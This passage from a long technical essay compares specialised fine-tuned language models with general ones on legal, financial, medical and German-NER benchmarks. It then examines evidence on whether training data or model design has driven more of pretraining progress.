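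The main test was Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), whose tasks have the same structure as the training tasks. According to Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, which summarises the training partner's account, Tenet passed 19.7% of LAB tasks and the untuned Kimi K3 passed 10.8%. Tenet ranked second on LAB and first on a newer, held-out set of 50 contract tasks, where it beat the untuned model by 2 percentage points, or one task.

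A LAB task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion, so small differences in the share of criteria met lead to larger differences in the pass rate. If each of 50 criteria had the same independent chance p of being met, the chance of meeting all of them would be p⁵⁰, which is 3.5% at p = 0.935 and 15.2% at p = 0.963. The effect is similar but milder in real scores. In the October 2026 results of Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside test on 120 held-out LAB tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks, while the untuned Kimi K3 met 93.5% and passed 12.9%. Tenet's near-doubling of the pass rate could therefore come from meeting a few more criteria in every hundred. How much that would matter to a lawyer depends on which criteria they were.

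The harness can matter as much as the training. The Chinese developer of Kimi K3, Tenet's base model, reports on its Kimi site that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the untuned model at 26.7% on LAB with a minimal harness, compared with Tenet's 19.7% in Harvey's setting. The two scores are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis also used a different model as judge. On APEX Agents, a benchmark by another company, moving the untuned Kimi K3 into Harvey's harness raised its score from 58.8% to 67.5%. Harvey ran Tenet in that harness but used the published scores for the other models, so part of Tenet's lead there may come from the harness.

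Tenet's improvement was also uneven. On the hard questions of PRBench, a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, it met 36.8% of the criteria and the untuned model met 36.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The training taught Tenet to do long tasks that use files, but apparently did little to improve its legal reasoning.

Another Harvey experiment separates the effects of software and training more clearly. The task was to find risks in up to 80 million tokens of documents behind a company takeover. No existing model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 met 46.1% in a new harness that let it delegate reading to helper models. After fine-tuning on its own best runs, the same model in the same harness met 60.1%. Most of the gain came from the training, which corrected the model's tendency to delegate too little.

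The company Noeri deliberately changes the data, the harness and the model together. Its *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes an automated loop that starts from an open-weight model and revises all three for one use. In November 2026, Noeri published results for eight uses. The table gives each system's highest score, regardless of cost per task.

| Benchmark | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
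|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's LAB (legal work) | 40.5 | 18.5 | 7.7 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4 | 35.8 | 22.0 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 67.8 | 56.0 | 48.9 |
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0 | 55.4 | 40.2 |
| HealthBench Professional (healthcare) | 66.1 | 59.2 | 61.0 |
| MLCR (medical records) | 79.9 | 79.9 | 73.5 |
| DrugDiscoveryBench | 75.7 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| LabBench2 (biology research) | 80.0 | 70.3 | 81.4 |

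Noeri's systems led on five benchmarks, tied on two and were slightly behind on biology research. The healthcare lead of 5.1 points is less than twice the standard error of the difference (about 3.5 points), so it may be due to chance. The four larger leads are on tests that give credit for meeting specific requirements, and three of those tests count a task only if every requirement is met. Practice on the exact form of a task ought to help most on tests like these. General models did best on biology and drug discovery, which probably depend more on broad scientific knowledge. Noeri's systems were also usually cheaper, and on medical records they matched Claude Opus 5.5 at about a seventh of the cost.

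On PRBench, the untuned DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.7% and Noeri's version of it scored 66.0%. On LAB, Noeri reports 40.5%, while Vals AI gave the untuned model 14.2% on a slightly later version of the test. Both gaps are large, but the loop changed data, software and model together, so neither shows how much the data contributed. Noeri also compared its systems with the models that most teams deploy, not the strongest ones, and its comparison omits Gemini 4 Argon, which led LAB in October. The competing models' scores also depend on the test setting. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 18.5% of LAB tasks in Noeri's test and 9.2% in Vals AI's.

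### Specialised models that lost

BloombergGPT is the best-known specialised model that general ones overtook. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch in 2023 on 363 billion tokens of financial text and a similar amount of general text. It was never open, but it is the largest early test of whether training on a field's text makes a model better at that field's tasks. By July 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues had compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* Their table below also includes a small model fine-tuned for each task. The last row gives accuracy. The other rows give F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds.

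| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Tone towards a given company or topic | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial contracts | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step questions on company accounts | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT in four of the five comparisons, with the widest margins on judging the tone of news and on calculation. BloombergGPT did better at finding names, but GPT-NeoX, an older open model with no special financial training, matched its score of 61.0. GPT-4 is probably much larger, so the result doesn't show that financial text is useless, only that it was not enough to make up for the other differences between the models.

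The small models did far better than BloombergGPT, and they beat GPT-4 on headlines, on finding names and on classifying the relation between two companies or people in a filing (56.3 to 46.9). The name-finder in the last column is a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than language models. It scored 82.7 when trained on contracts like those in the test, but 17.2 when trained on general text. The test has only 98 items, but a 65-point gap is too wide to be due to chance.

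Later specialised finance models have not fared much better on new tests. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) presents problems such as compound-interest calculations, with code that checks each step. The best of five finance models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got 52.8% of the final answers right, compared with 65.4% for a general Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 84.7% for GPT-4.1.

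*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) compares the general chat version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one test, the models chose the right definition of a term in a patient's notes from five options. In the other, they judged whether a term in the notes was jargon that a layperson would not understand.

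| Model | Choosing the definition | Spotting jargon |
|---|---|---|
| General Llama 3.1 | 76.1% (73.8 to 78.2) | 58.8% (57.0 to 60.6) |
| UltraMedical | 74.1% (71.8 to 76.3) | 53.1% (51.3 to 54.9) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They overlap for definitions, so the models may be equally good at those. On spotting jargon, where guessing gives 50%, the medical model was clearly worse. Of the 368 errors that only it made, 367 were ordinary terms that it called jargon. It had learned to treat words in a medical setting as technical. When Keng and Sun turned down the few internal components behind that tendency, the gap closed, so the fine-tuning had shifted the model's threshold rather than erased its knowledge. The test covered one small model that nobody had trained to judge what laypeople find hard. Such losses aren't inevitable. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* describes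 a specialised open-weight model with 35 billion parameters that improved even at abilities its developers had not targeted, with almost no forgetting.

### German names: a win that the domain doesn't explain

Finding names and other key terms in text is called named entity recognition. Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026), in *NER-D*, gathered 13 German datasets for it from nine domains, including law, medicine, finance and archaeology. They tested three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model. Without any tuning the best open model was level with GPT-5.4 mini, at an average F1 of 50.7 against 50.4. After fine-tuning on labelled sentences, the open models were well ahead on most datasets. These are the results for one of them, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters:

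| Dataset | Training sentences | Untuned | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned | GPT-5.4 mini, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural research | 581 | 58.2 | 69.2 | 85.7 | 44.1 |
| Company outsourcing | 758 | 63.9 | 69.2 | 84.4 | 61.4 |
| Archaeology | 7,704 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 68.1 | 47.6 |
| Public services (law) | 10,718 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 |
| Court decisions (law) | 22,754 | 21.7 | 42.7 | 40.1 | 23.9 |

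Agriculture and archaeology aren't among the hardest domains, so distance from everyday text doesn't explain the results. Neither does the number of examples. Qwen gained 27 points from fine-tuning on 581 sentences about agriculture, but only 18 from 22,754 sentences of court decisions, where putting five examples in the prompt worked slightly better than fine-tuning. Brinner and colleagues conclude that the scores depend more on each dataset's labels and annotation rules than on its domain. Crop species, pH values and latitudes are easy to recognise once a model knows to label them. The public-services labels include conditions and legal grounds for an action, whose boundaries are a matter of convention. Much of what fine-tuning teaches here is probably what the annotators wanted labelled. The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini is also lopsided, since that model received no examples and is far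 from the strongest general one.

### What separates the wins from the losses

| Task | Specialised model | Best general model in the test | Untuned base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting investors' documents | 84.7 | 78.2 | 44.8 |
| Database queries | 91.4 | mid-80s | not discussed |
| PRBench, finance and law (Noeri) | 66.0 | 55.4 | 48.7 |
| Harvey's LAB (Tenet) | 19.7 | one model above Tenet | 10.8 |
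| Names in agricultural research | 85.7 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| Questions on accounts (BloombergGPT) | 43.4 | 76.5 | none, trained from scratch |
| Financial calculations | 52.8 | 84.7 | not given |
| Spotting medical jargon | 53.1 | none tested | 58.8 |

The winning models all trained on the task itself, with answers that someone had checked. Data from the same field is a much looser match than data from the same task. BloombergGPT trained on financial text, UltraMedical on medical data, and the small finance models on other financial material, but all of them were then tested on a task they had not practised. Gururangan and colleagues saw the same pattern when a model adapted to one biomedical task did worse than plain RoBERTa on another.

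Secret labels matter less than the Bridgewater result suggests. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own edition of the study, credits "proprietary investor-taste labels" and contrasts them with public financial text. However, it includes no model trained on public text for comparison. The database model won on a public task after experts had repaired public labels, and Tenet used no customer data. Private labels are an advantage because competitors can't train on them, but they still have to be correct, and Bridgewater's first set of private labels wasn't.

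The tacit part of expert judgement, which experts can't put into words, looks smaller than the study's framing implies. Written instructions alone raised the frontier models' scores from about 50% to 78.2% at best, so experts could explain most of what the models were missing. Tacit judgement could account for at most the fine-tuned model's remaining 6.5-point lead, and some of that may come from practice with the format. Thinking Machines doesn't report how often two investors agree, so it's hard to tell how close the fine-tuned model's 84.7% is to the highest achievable score.

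A narrow output helps specialised models, as it did when small ones beat GPT-4 on headlines and names. When the answer is one of a few labels, a small model only has to learn where the boundaries between them lie, and broad ability matters less. GPT-4 did better than the small models on multi-step calculation, where one wrong step makes the answer wrong. But the medical model failed at spotting jargon, which also has a narrow output, because its training had moved the boundary the wrong way. Specialised training still helped on LAB tasks, which require writing long documents, probably because the grading breaks each document into about 50 narrow checks.

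### How long a lead lasts

Dredze, Winata and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on BloombergGPT, argue in *Academics Can Contribute to Domain-Specialized Language Models* that research should return to models for particular fields and tasks. They write that general commercial models dominate academic leaderboards, and that this has drawn researchers into improving leaderboard scores. But a leaderboard combines results from many tasks, so a model can lead it while underperforming in a specialised domain, where adapted models do better. They add that university groups can't afford to compete on general models but can contribute to specialised ones.

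The usual objection to specialised models is that the next general model catches up with them. BloombergGPT is the standard example, and Harvey had a similar experience. Sacra's *Workflow Ownership Replaces Model Moat*, an analyst's account, reports that Harvey dropped an earlier custom legal model after frontier models beat it on a legal benchmark. A Harvey speaker quoted in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* says that post-training used not to be worthwhile because the next pretrained model quickly matched any gain, but thinks this has changed now that open models are competitive.

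Results on LAB support both points. In the test by Artificial Analysis, the untuned Kimi went from 0% to 26.7% between versions K2.6 and K3, a bigger jump than Tenet's training produced in Harvey's setting. By 30 October, ten weeks after Tenet's announcement, four models in the test by Vals AI had each passed more than 23% of the tasks, compared with Tenet's 19.7%. However, the test had changed slightly in between, and the untuned Kimi K3's score had risen by about two points. A few weeks later, Noeri's system scored higher than all four, though that score came from Noeri's own run of the older version.

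Specialised models' advantage looks more durable on Bridgewater's tasks. The researchers found GPT-5.4 only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on these tasks, though it cost 43% more. Laboratories have little reason to teach general models what one fund's investors find interesting, whereas they all want models that are good at legal drafting and database queries, and these skills improve with general reasoning. Dredze and colleagues' case is therefore stronger for tasks that only one organisation defines than for whole fields such as finance or medicine.

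Even when a general model catches up and the tuned model loses its advantage, the team keeps the labels, graders and training recipe, which it can apply to the next open model. Harvey's partners have already done this. Fireworks AI's *Open Source Agents Frontier Advisors* describes fine-tuning Kimi K2.6 on LAB tasks, after which it passed 15 of 100, and Tenet repeated the exercise with K3. Tenet's training took two months on 150 processors, so a specialised model is most worthwhile where people use it heavily between retrainings.

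## Has data or model design driven more of the progress?

Most of the specialised models in the last section kept the architecture of the open model they started from, so their gains show the effect of better training but not of better design. General models let us compare the two, because researchers have published new open designs and new public corpora almost every year since 2019.

Forecasters usually split the progress of language models into two parts. One is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The other, which they call algorithmic progress, is whatever compute doesn't explain. The best-known estimate of it comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered more than 200 results on two old tests of word prediction and fitted a scaling law to them. In this fit, each passing year makes a model behave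 as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really has. For text, the formula is:

effective data = D × e^(g × years)

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Their method uses "effective data", which is the number of training tokens adjusted for a yearly rate of improvement. Effective data grows both when the text gets better and when a new model design learns more from the same text, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell the two apart.

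In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of this so-called algorithmic progress comes from better data. In his experience, few changes to architecture or training methods in the previous three years had made a large difference. Over the same period, developers had moved from barely filtered web pages to synthetic text and expert-written examples aimed at the skills they wanted. His main example compares Llama 2, Meta's model from 2023, with Qwen 3 from 2025. The two have almost the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen 3 scores far higher. He credits its larger training corpus and, above all, that corpus's much closer match to what the benchmarks measure. The example can't settle the question, because neither company has published its corpus and outsiders can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the closer match.

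Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, has since moved somewhat towards this view. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, he calls Millidge's argument the best he knows for crediting data. He also points out that his best guess for software progress, about 10x a year, implies a million-fold efficiency gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. The two networks don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

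Millidge also proposed training models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on a 2022 corpus and a 2025 corpus with the same compute, to see whether changing the recipe or changing the data matters more. He would have bet on the data, but said he could be wrong.

### Training old recipes on new corpora

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a larger version of this test. They trained models with combinations of open recipes and public corpora chosen to represent the years from 2019 to 2025, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. A recipe here includes the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), the starting values of the parameters and the schedule of step sizes. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked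 to, to Ultra-FineWeb, the classifier-filtered version of FineWeb.

The comparison used the average score on ten question-answering benchmarks rather than loss, because any test text resembles some corpora more than others, which would have made comparing losses unfair. At the largest budget, changing the corpus gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and changing the recipe gave 3.7.

Researchers can calculate such a multiplier by training models on the old and new corpora with several compute budgets. They plot a curve of score against compute for each corpus, on an axis where each step is a tenfold increase in compute. The multiplier is the compute needed to reach a given score with the old corpus, divided by the compute needed to reach it with the new one. A multiplier of 12.0 at 10¹⁹ operations means that a model trained on the new corpus needs only about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ operations to match one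 trained on the old corpus with 10¹⁹.

Where the curves are roughly straight and parallel, the calculation is simple:

multiplier = 10^(d / s)

Here d is the number of points the change adds at equal compute, and s is the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds. If s is 10, for illustration, a gain of 5.7 points is a multiplier of 3.7, and a gain of 10.8 points is a multiplier of 12.0.

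Patel and Han lead with the ratio of the two multipliers, 3.24, which makes data's advantage look larger than it is in points. In the illustration, data adds 1.9 times as many points as the recipe, or about two-thirds of the improvement.

The multiplier also depends heavily on the slope. If s were 5, the recipe's 5.7 points would correspond to a multiplier of 13.8. Scores flatten as a benchmark approaches its ceiling, so a small gain in points there becomes a very large multiplier.

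The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent of each other. Patel and Han fitted a model in which each score is a sum:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

This additive model explained 88% of the variance in the scores, so a corpus that helped one recipe generally helped the others by a similar amount. Because the gains in points add, the corresponding multipliers multiply (12.0 × 3.7 is about 44). Anyone with an older but workable recipe could have had most of the benefit of the new data without changing the model design. The remaining 12% is noise plus any cases where a recipe and a corpus suit each other unusually well or badly. A bad match may explain why FineWeb and DCLM, both strong in their makers' tests, did worse when Karpathy tried them in nanochat.

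### What the grid can and can't show

The models were tiny. By the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. The largest current pretraining runs use roughly 50 million times as much compute. The benchmarks were also fairly easy, and most were multiple choice. The relative contributions of data and design might be different on competition maths or long programming tasks, which models of this size can't do at all.

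Patel and Han acknowledge that scoring models on benchmarks instead of loss adds noise, and they ran several random seeds to tighten their estimates. In the nanochat record, seven runs of the same setup differed by up to 1.65 points, which is a multiplier of nearly 1.5 with s at 10. Noise on this scale could move the 3.7 noticeably, but it is unlikely to reverse the order of 3.7 and 12.0.

The Pile was the one exception to the trend in the grid. It is newer and far more varied than OpenWebText, with large amounts of academic papers, code and legal text, but models trained on it scored lower. This is probably because little of that material resembles the questions in the ten benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile might well have scored higher than those trained on OpenWebText on a coding test.

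The Pile's result also affects how to read the 12.0 multiplier, which combines data quality and domain fit because a benchmark score can't separate them. Ultra-FineWeb's developers used the performance of small trained models to check and revise their filter, so its lead on question-answering benchmarks comes partly from tuning the data to them. This fits Millidge's idea of data progress, since he counts closeness to the benchmarks as the main way data has improved. The 12.0 is therefore a narrower claim than that the text has become 12 times better.

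The grid also starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The recipe's 3.7 therefore leaves out any gain from the invention of the transformer in 2017.

### Experiments that hold the data fixed

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained very small transformers on the same C4 text, undoing one modern feature at a time. For each feature, they measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss.

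| Modern feature | Older version | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule of step sizes | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

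These gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a transformer with four features rolled back to their 2017 versions. Multiplying the gains measured for each feature separately predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient (or 2.7 times by another reading of the same experiments). They compare the single-feature tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T. Testing features one at a time therefore makes design progress look larger than it was.

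The switch to the transformer made training much more efficient. Before 2017, the leading models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Because its advantage grew with scale, no single multiplier describes the improvement.

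Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and found a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. Two changes, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Chinchilla scaling, named after a Google DeepMind model, is a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. The smaller changes together contributed little.

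The extrapolation covers a factor of more than ten thousand in compute, from models with at most 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The total is therefore less reliable than the pattern, in which a few rare design changes have enormous effects and the rest add up to less than 10x. On that pattern, 2019 to 2025 was a quiet period for design, and a grid covering 2012 to 2018 would probably have favoured model design over data.

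Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Using other studies, they estimated that it contributed up to 3x, because most historical web corpora were within a factor of three of one another in the DCLM comparisons. The DCLM team claims 10x for its best corpus, and Gundlach and colleagues now cite Patel and Han's work as a sign that newer corpora could matter more. Their total falls short of Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and they list data selection as one possible explanation. A data multiplier of 12 would fill that gap, but it comes from benchmark scores between 2019 and 2025, while Ho and colleagues measured loss.

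### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest named after an earlier training program by Karpathy, gives a third view of how much design contributes when the data is fixed. Entrants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss on FineWeb text. Unlike on the nanochat leaderboard, they can't change the corpus. A researcher on the Origin paper analysed the records in 2026 and found that changes to design and training had improved efficiency by about 1.6x a year since GPT-2, or roughly 30x in total.

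The contest records have improved much faster than the grid suggests, since a recipe multiplier of 3.7 over six years works out at 1.24x a year. For 2019 to 2023, the pace of the records implies a gain of 6.8x, while the Origin experiments give 2.85x. Part of the difference probably arises because entrants tune everything to one model size and one target, and some of their tricks are unlikely to work elsewhere. Published recipes like OLMo 2's have to work for models dozens of times larger, so their developers have less reason to maximise efficiency at small scale.

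The speedrun can't measure gains from data, but the analysis estimates them from Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 seems to have processed about 100 billion tokens by going over a much smaller corpus many times. Karpathy matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. That looks like a data gain of 3x to 4x, but the newer model also saw each page only once and had a better balance of parameters to tokens. OpenAI could have achieved much of this reduction in tokens in 2019 by collecting more text of the same quality and using it as Karpathy did. The analysis therefore puts the gain from data quality alone at 2x to 4x for 2019 to 2023. It estimates the combined gain from better text and better use of it at 10x or more at some scales, which would raise the speedrun's total from about 30x to about 300x.

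Much of the disagreement is about how to classify improvements. Gundlach and colleagues count the Chinchilla correction as an algorithm, while the speedrun analysis counts it as a better way of using data. Patel and Han separate everything about the text from everything about training.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) makes a similar breakdown of the fall in training cost. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and an early 2026 version of nanochat matched it for about $73, or about 600 times less. Steven Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, and he says he is no expert in training language models. His factor of 5 for learning algorithms, which includes model design, agrees with his reading of the Origin paper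 that everything since the transformer has added less than 10x.

| Estimate | Period | Recipe or design | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, at 10¹⁹ operations | 2019–2025 | 3.7x | 12.0x |
| Byrnes, for nanochat | 2019–2026 | 5x | 8x |
| Speedrun records | 2019–2026 | about 30x | 2x to 4x for quality, 2019–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 2012–2023 | 7.9x, with the transformer | up to 3x, from other studies |

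The two estimates that favour data both use benchmark scores, and the two that favour design both measure loss. The choice of measure probably contributes to this split. Byrnes expects better data to improve benchmark scores and performance in applications more than loss. A developer who selects educational pages changes what the model knows about, which directly helps it on a knowledge test. For the same reason, the speedrun analysis supports Millidge's thesis more strongly when it is applied to performance on specialised benchmarks, which are what the teams building specialised open models want to win.

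### Two designs on identical French text

The clearest result in favour of design comes from encoders, the family of models that includes BERT and RoBERTa. ModernBERT's developers reported that their model, which Touchent and de la Clergerie later adapted to medicine, beat an older design, DeBERTaV3. They didn't publish their training text, so the improvement could have come from either the design or the data.

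Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, removed the difference in data. A French DeBERTaV3 and a French RoBERTa already existed, both trained on the same public corpus of 275 billion tokens. The researchers trained a ModernBERT on that corpus too. Then they trained a second ModernBERT on a more strictly filtered corpus of a trillion tokens, built partly with a classifier that had learned from Llama 3's ratings of web pages. After fine-tuning each model on each task with five random seeds, they got these average scores:

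| Design | Corpus | Finding names | Answering questions | Classifying reviews | Spotting paraphrases | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Shared | 91.99 | 80.39 | 95.07 | 92.00 | 81.75 |
| ModernBERT | Shared | 92.03 | 81.34 | 95.18 | 92.79 | 83.28 |
| DeBERTaV3 | Shared | 93.40 | 83.04 | 95.63 | 93.06 | 84.82 |
| ModernBERT | Filtered | 91.80 | 81.11 | 95.04 | 92.55 | 83.66 |

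Trained on the same text, the older DeBERTaV3 beat ModernBERT on every task, although its lead on paraphrases is within the noise. DeBERTaV3 made one pass over the corpus, while ModernBERT made more than three. Changing ModernBERT's corpus mattered much less. With filtered text, ModernBERT learned faster early on, but its final scores were slightly higher on inference and slightly lower on the other four tasks.

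Extra training on long documents later gave the filtered version a small lead in question answering, 82.19 to 81.68. That was still below DeBERTaV3.

Model design here includes the training objective as well as the architecture, and DeBERTaV3 differs from ModernBERT in both. Its architecture handles a word's meaning and position separately, and it is trained to spot words that a small helper model has replaced with plausible alternatives. ModernBERT is trained to guess hidden words, as RoBERTa is. The experiment rules out data as the cause of the gap, but it doesn't show whether the architecture or the objective caused it.

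ModernBERT's advantage is speed. It processed a trillion tokens in 1,300 processor-hours, while DeBERTaV3 took about 2,700 to process 275 billion. DeBERTaV3 therefore used about 7.5 times as much processor time per token, although part of the difference comes from software techniques that nobody had yet added to it.

This looks like the opposite of Patel and Han's result, but the training data differed much less. Both French corpora were large, recent collections of web text, whereas the grid compared 9 billion tokens from 2019 with a corpus that drew on six more years of work. Fine-tuning on labelled examples also hides differences in pretraining. In Gururangan and colleagues' experiments, extra biomedical text helped far more when labelled examples were scarce. Antoun and colleagues suspect that the French benchmarks are close to saturated.

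English results are consistent with this. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reproduced ModernBERT's recipe, with a few changes, on entirely public text. The resulting model averaged 88.9 on GLUE, compared with 88.4 for the original, so ModernBERT's score evidently didn't depend on a secret corpus. Leaving out the filtering in the later stages of training did make results worse. If two corpora are both large and reasonably clean, the choice between them seems to matter little for this kind of test.

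### Does data matter less in larger models?

Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so every bad page takes the place of something useful. A large model may have room for the bad pages and be able to learn from whatever is good in them.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests BETR, a method that matches web pages to benchmark questions. The paper compares models trained on the best-matched 3%, 10% and 30% of a web corpus, and on all of it. The strictest filter gave the best scores when training used little compute, but looser filters overtook it as compute grew. This shift was much more gradual when the model stayed the same size and only the training got longer, so the shift seems to come mostly from model size.

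In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested training with no filter at all. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The RefinedWeb rules kept 13% of the tokens and the full DCLM process kept 2.1%, or about 14 million. They trained models of many sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the data for as long as that helped, and measured the loss on other web and educational text.

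The researchers' smallest model, with 15 million parameters, always did worse on unfiltered text than on text from four of the five filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text beat all five filters after enough training. A 330-million-parameter model even ended up slightly better when the researchers added documents with the words in random order, using twice as many tokens of these as of real text. Shuffled documents still show which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris". False statements that look like good text would do real harm, but the researchers found few of them. In a sample of pages matched to MMLU questions, at least ten times as many supported the right answer as contradicted it.

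Some of this is due to scarcity. Fourteen million tokens is very little text, and a model that goes over it hundreds of times will run out of things to learn. Developers with all of Common Crawl can filter heavily and still have trillions of tokens. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples and larger models, then extended the trend to the 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool. They estimated that the unfiltered web would win there at about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ used by the largest current pretraining runs. By the usual formula for training compute, a run of that size with four passes over the pool would involve a model with more than 100 trillion parameters.

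So filtering will keep helping for some time, even at the frontier, although the filter should be less strict for larger models. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly argues that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text in bulk, and that a tiny set of excellent documents is too uniform to pretrain on.

The DCLM results also count against a rapid decline. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with about a thousand times the compute of the largest runs in the grid, and the choice between two filtered corpora still changed the MMLU score by more than 13 points. The 12.0 is probably too high for frontier models, but nobody has published a grid large enough to measure by how much. Most teams that build specialised models are far from the frontier, though, and the choice of text has the most effect on small models.

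### What a multiplier leaves out

A compute multiplier measures how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same result, so it is a poor measure of changes that make new results possible. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, measured the AdamW optimiser as only 1.67 times as efficient as plain SGD, with an advantage that doesn't grow with scale. Yet they also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD once the batches exceeded 128 sequences. A developer who needs enormous batches to keep thousands of processors busy would gain far more than 1.67x from AdamW. In the extreme case, the old method stops improving before it reaches the target, however much compute it is given, and the multiplier is undefined.

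Millidge himself now stresses this side of the question. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Millidge, 2026) argues that scaling became possible only once researchers had solved a series of problems, including finding optimisers that work at large scale, which many do not, and step-size schedules that keep training stable. A second note from the same month, *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), objects to the idea that architecture research is mostly a hunt for tweaks that lower the loss a little. These arguments don't contradict his thesis about data, but they do mean that a figure of 3.7x for design understates what designers have contributed, because much of their work went into making the next increase in compute usable.

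Patel and Han accept the point, and list mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, among the innovations of this kind. Byrnes adds the ability to handle long inputs. The original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but long texts took too much memory to be practical until researchers had made several changes to attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another. An average over ten fairly easy question-answering benchmarks doesn't measure this ability. The legal models in the last section had to read whole sets of client files, and better training text would not help a model that can't take in that much text at once.

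The comparison is also uneven in the other direction, because the grid covers only pretraining. Much recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, where data and method are hard to separate. A developer has to invent the training procedure and supply thousands of problems, checkers and simulated workplaces. Harvey's 1,750 legal tasks are data in any ordinary sense, and none of the estimates in the table includes anything like them.

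### The supply of good text

Better curation gets more out of a stock of text that hardly grows. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for all the text on the internet. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1% of its pool, or 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes over DCLM-Baseline. Many developers use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models exceed that ratio by up to 100 times.

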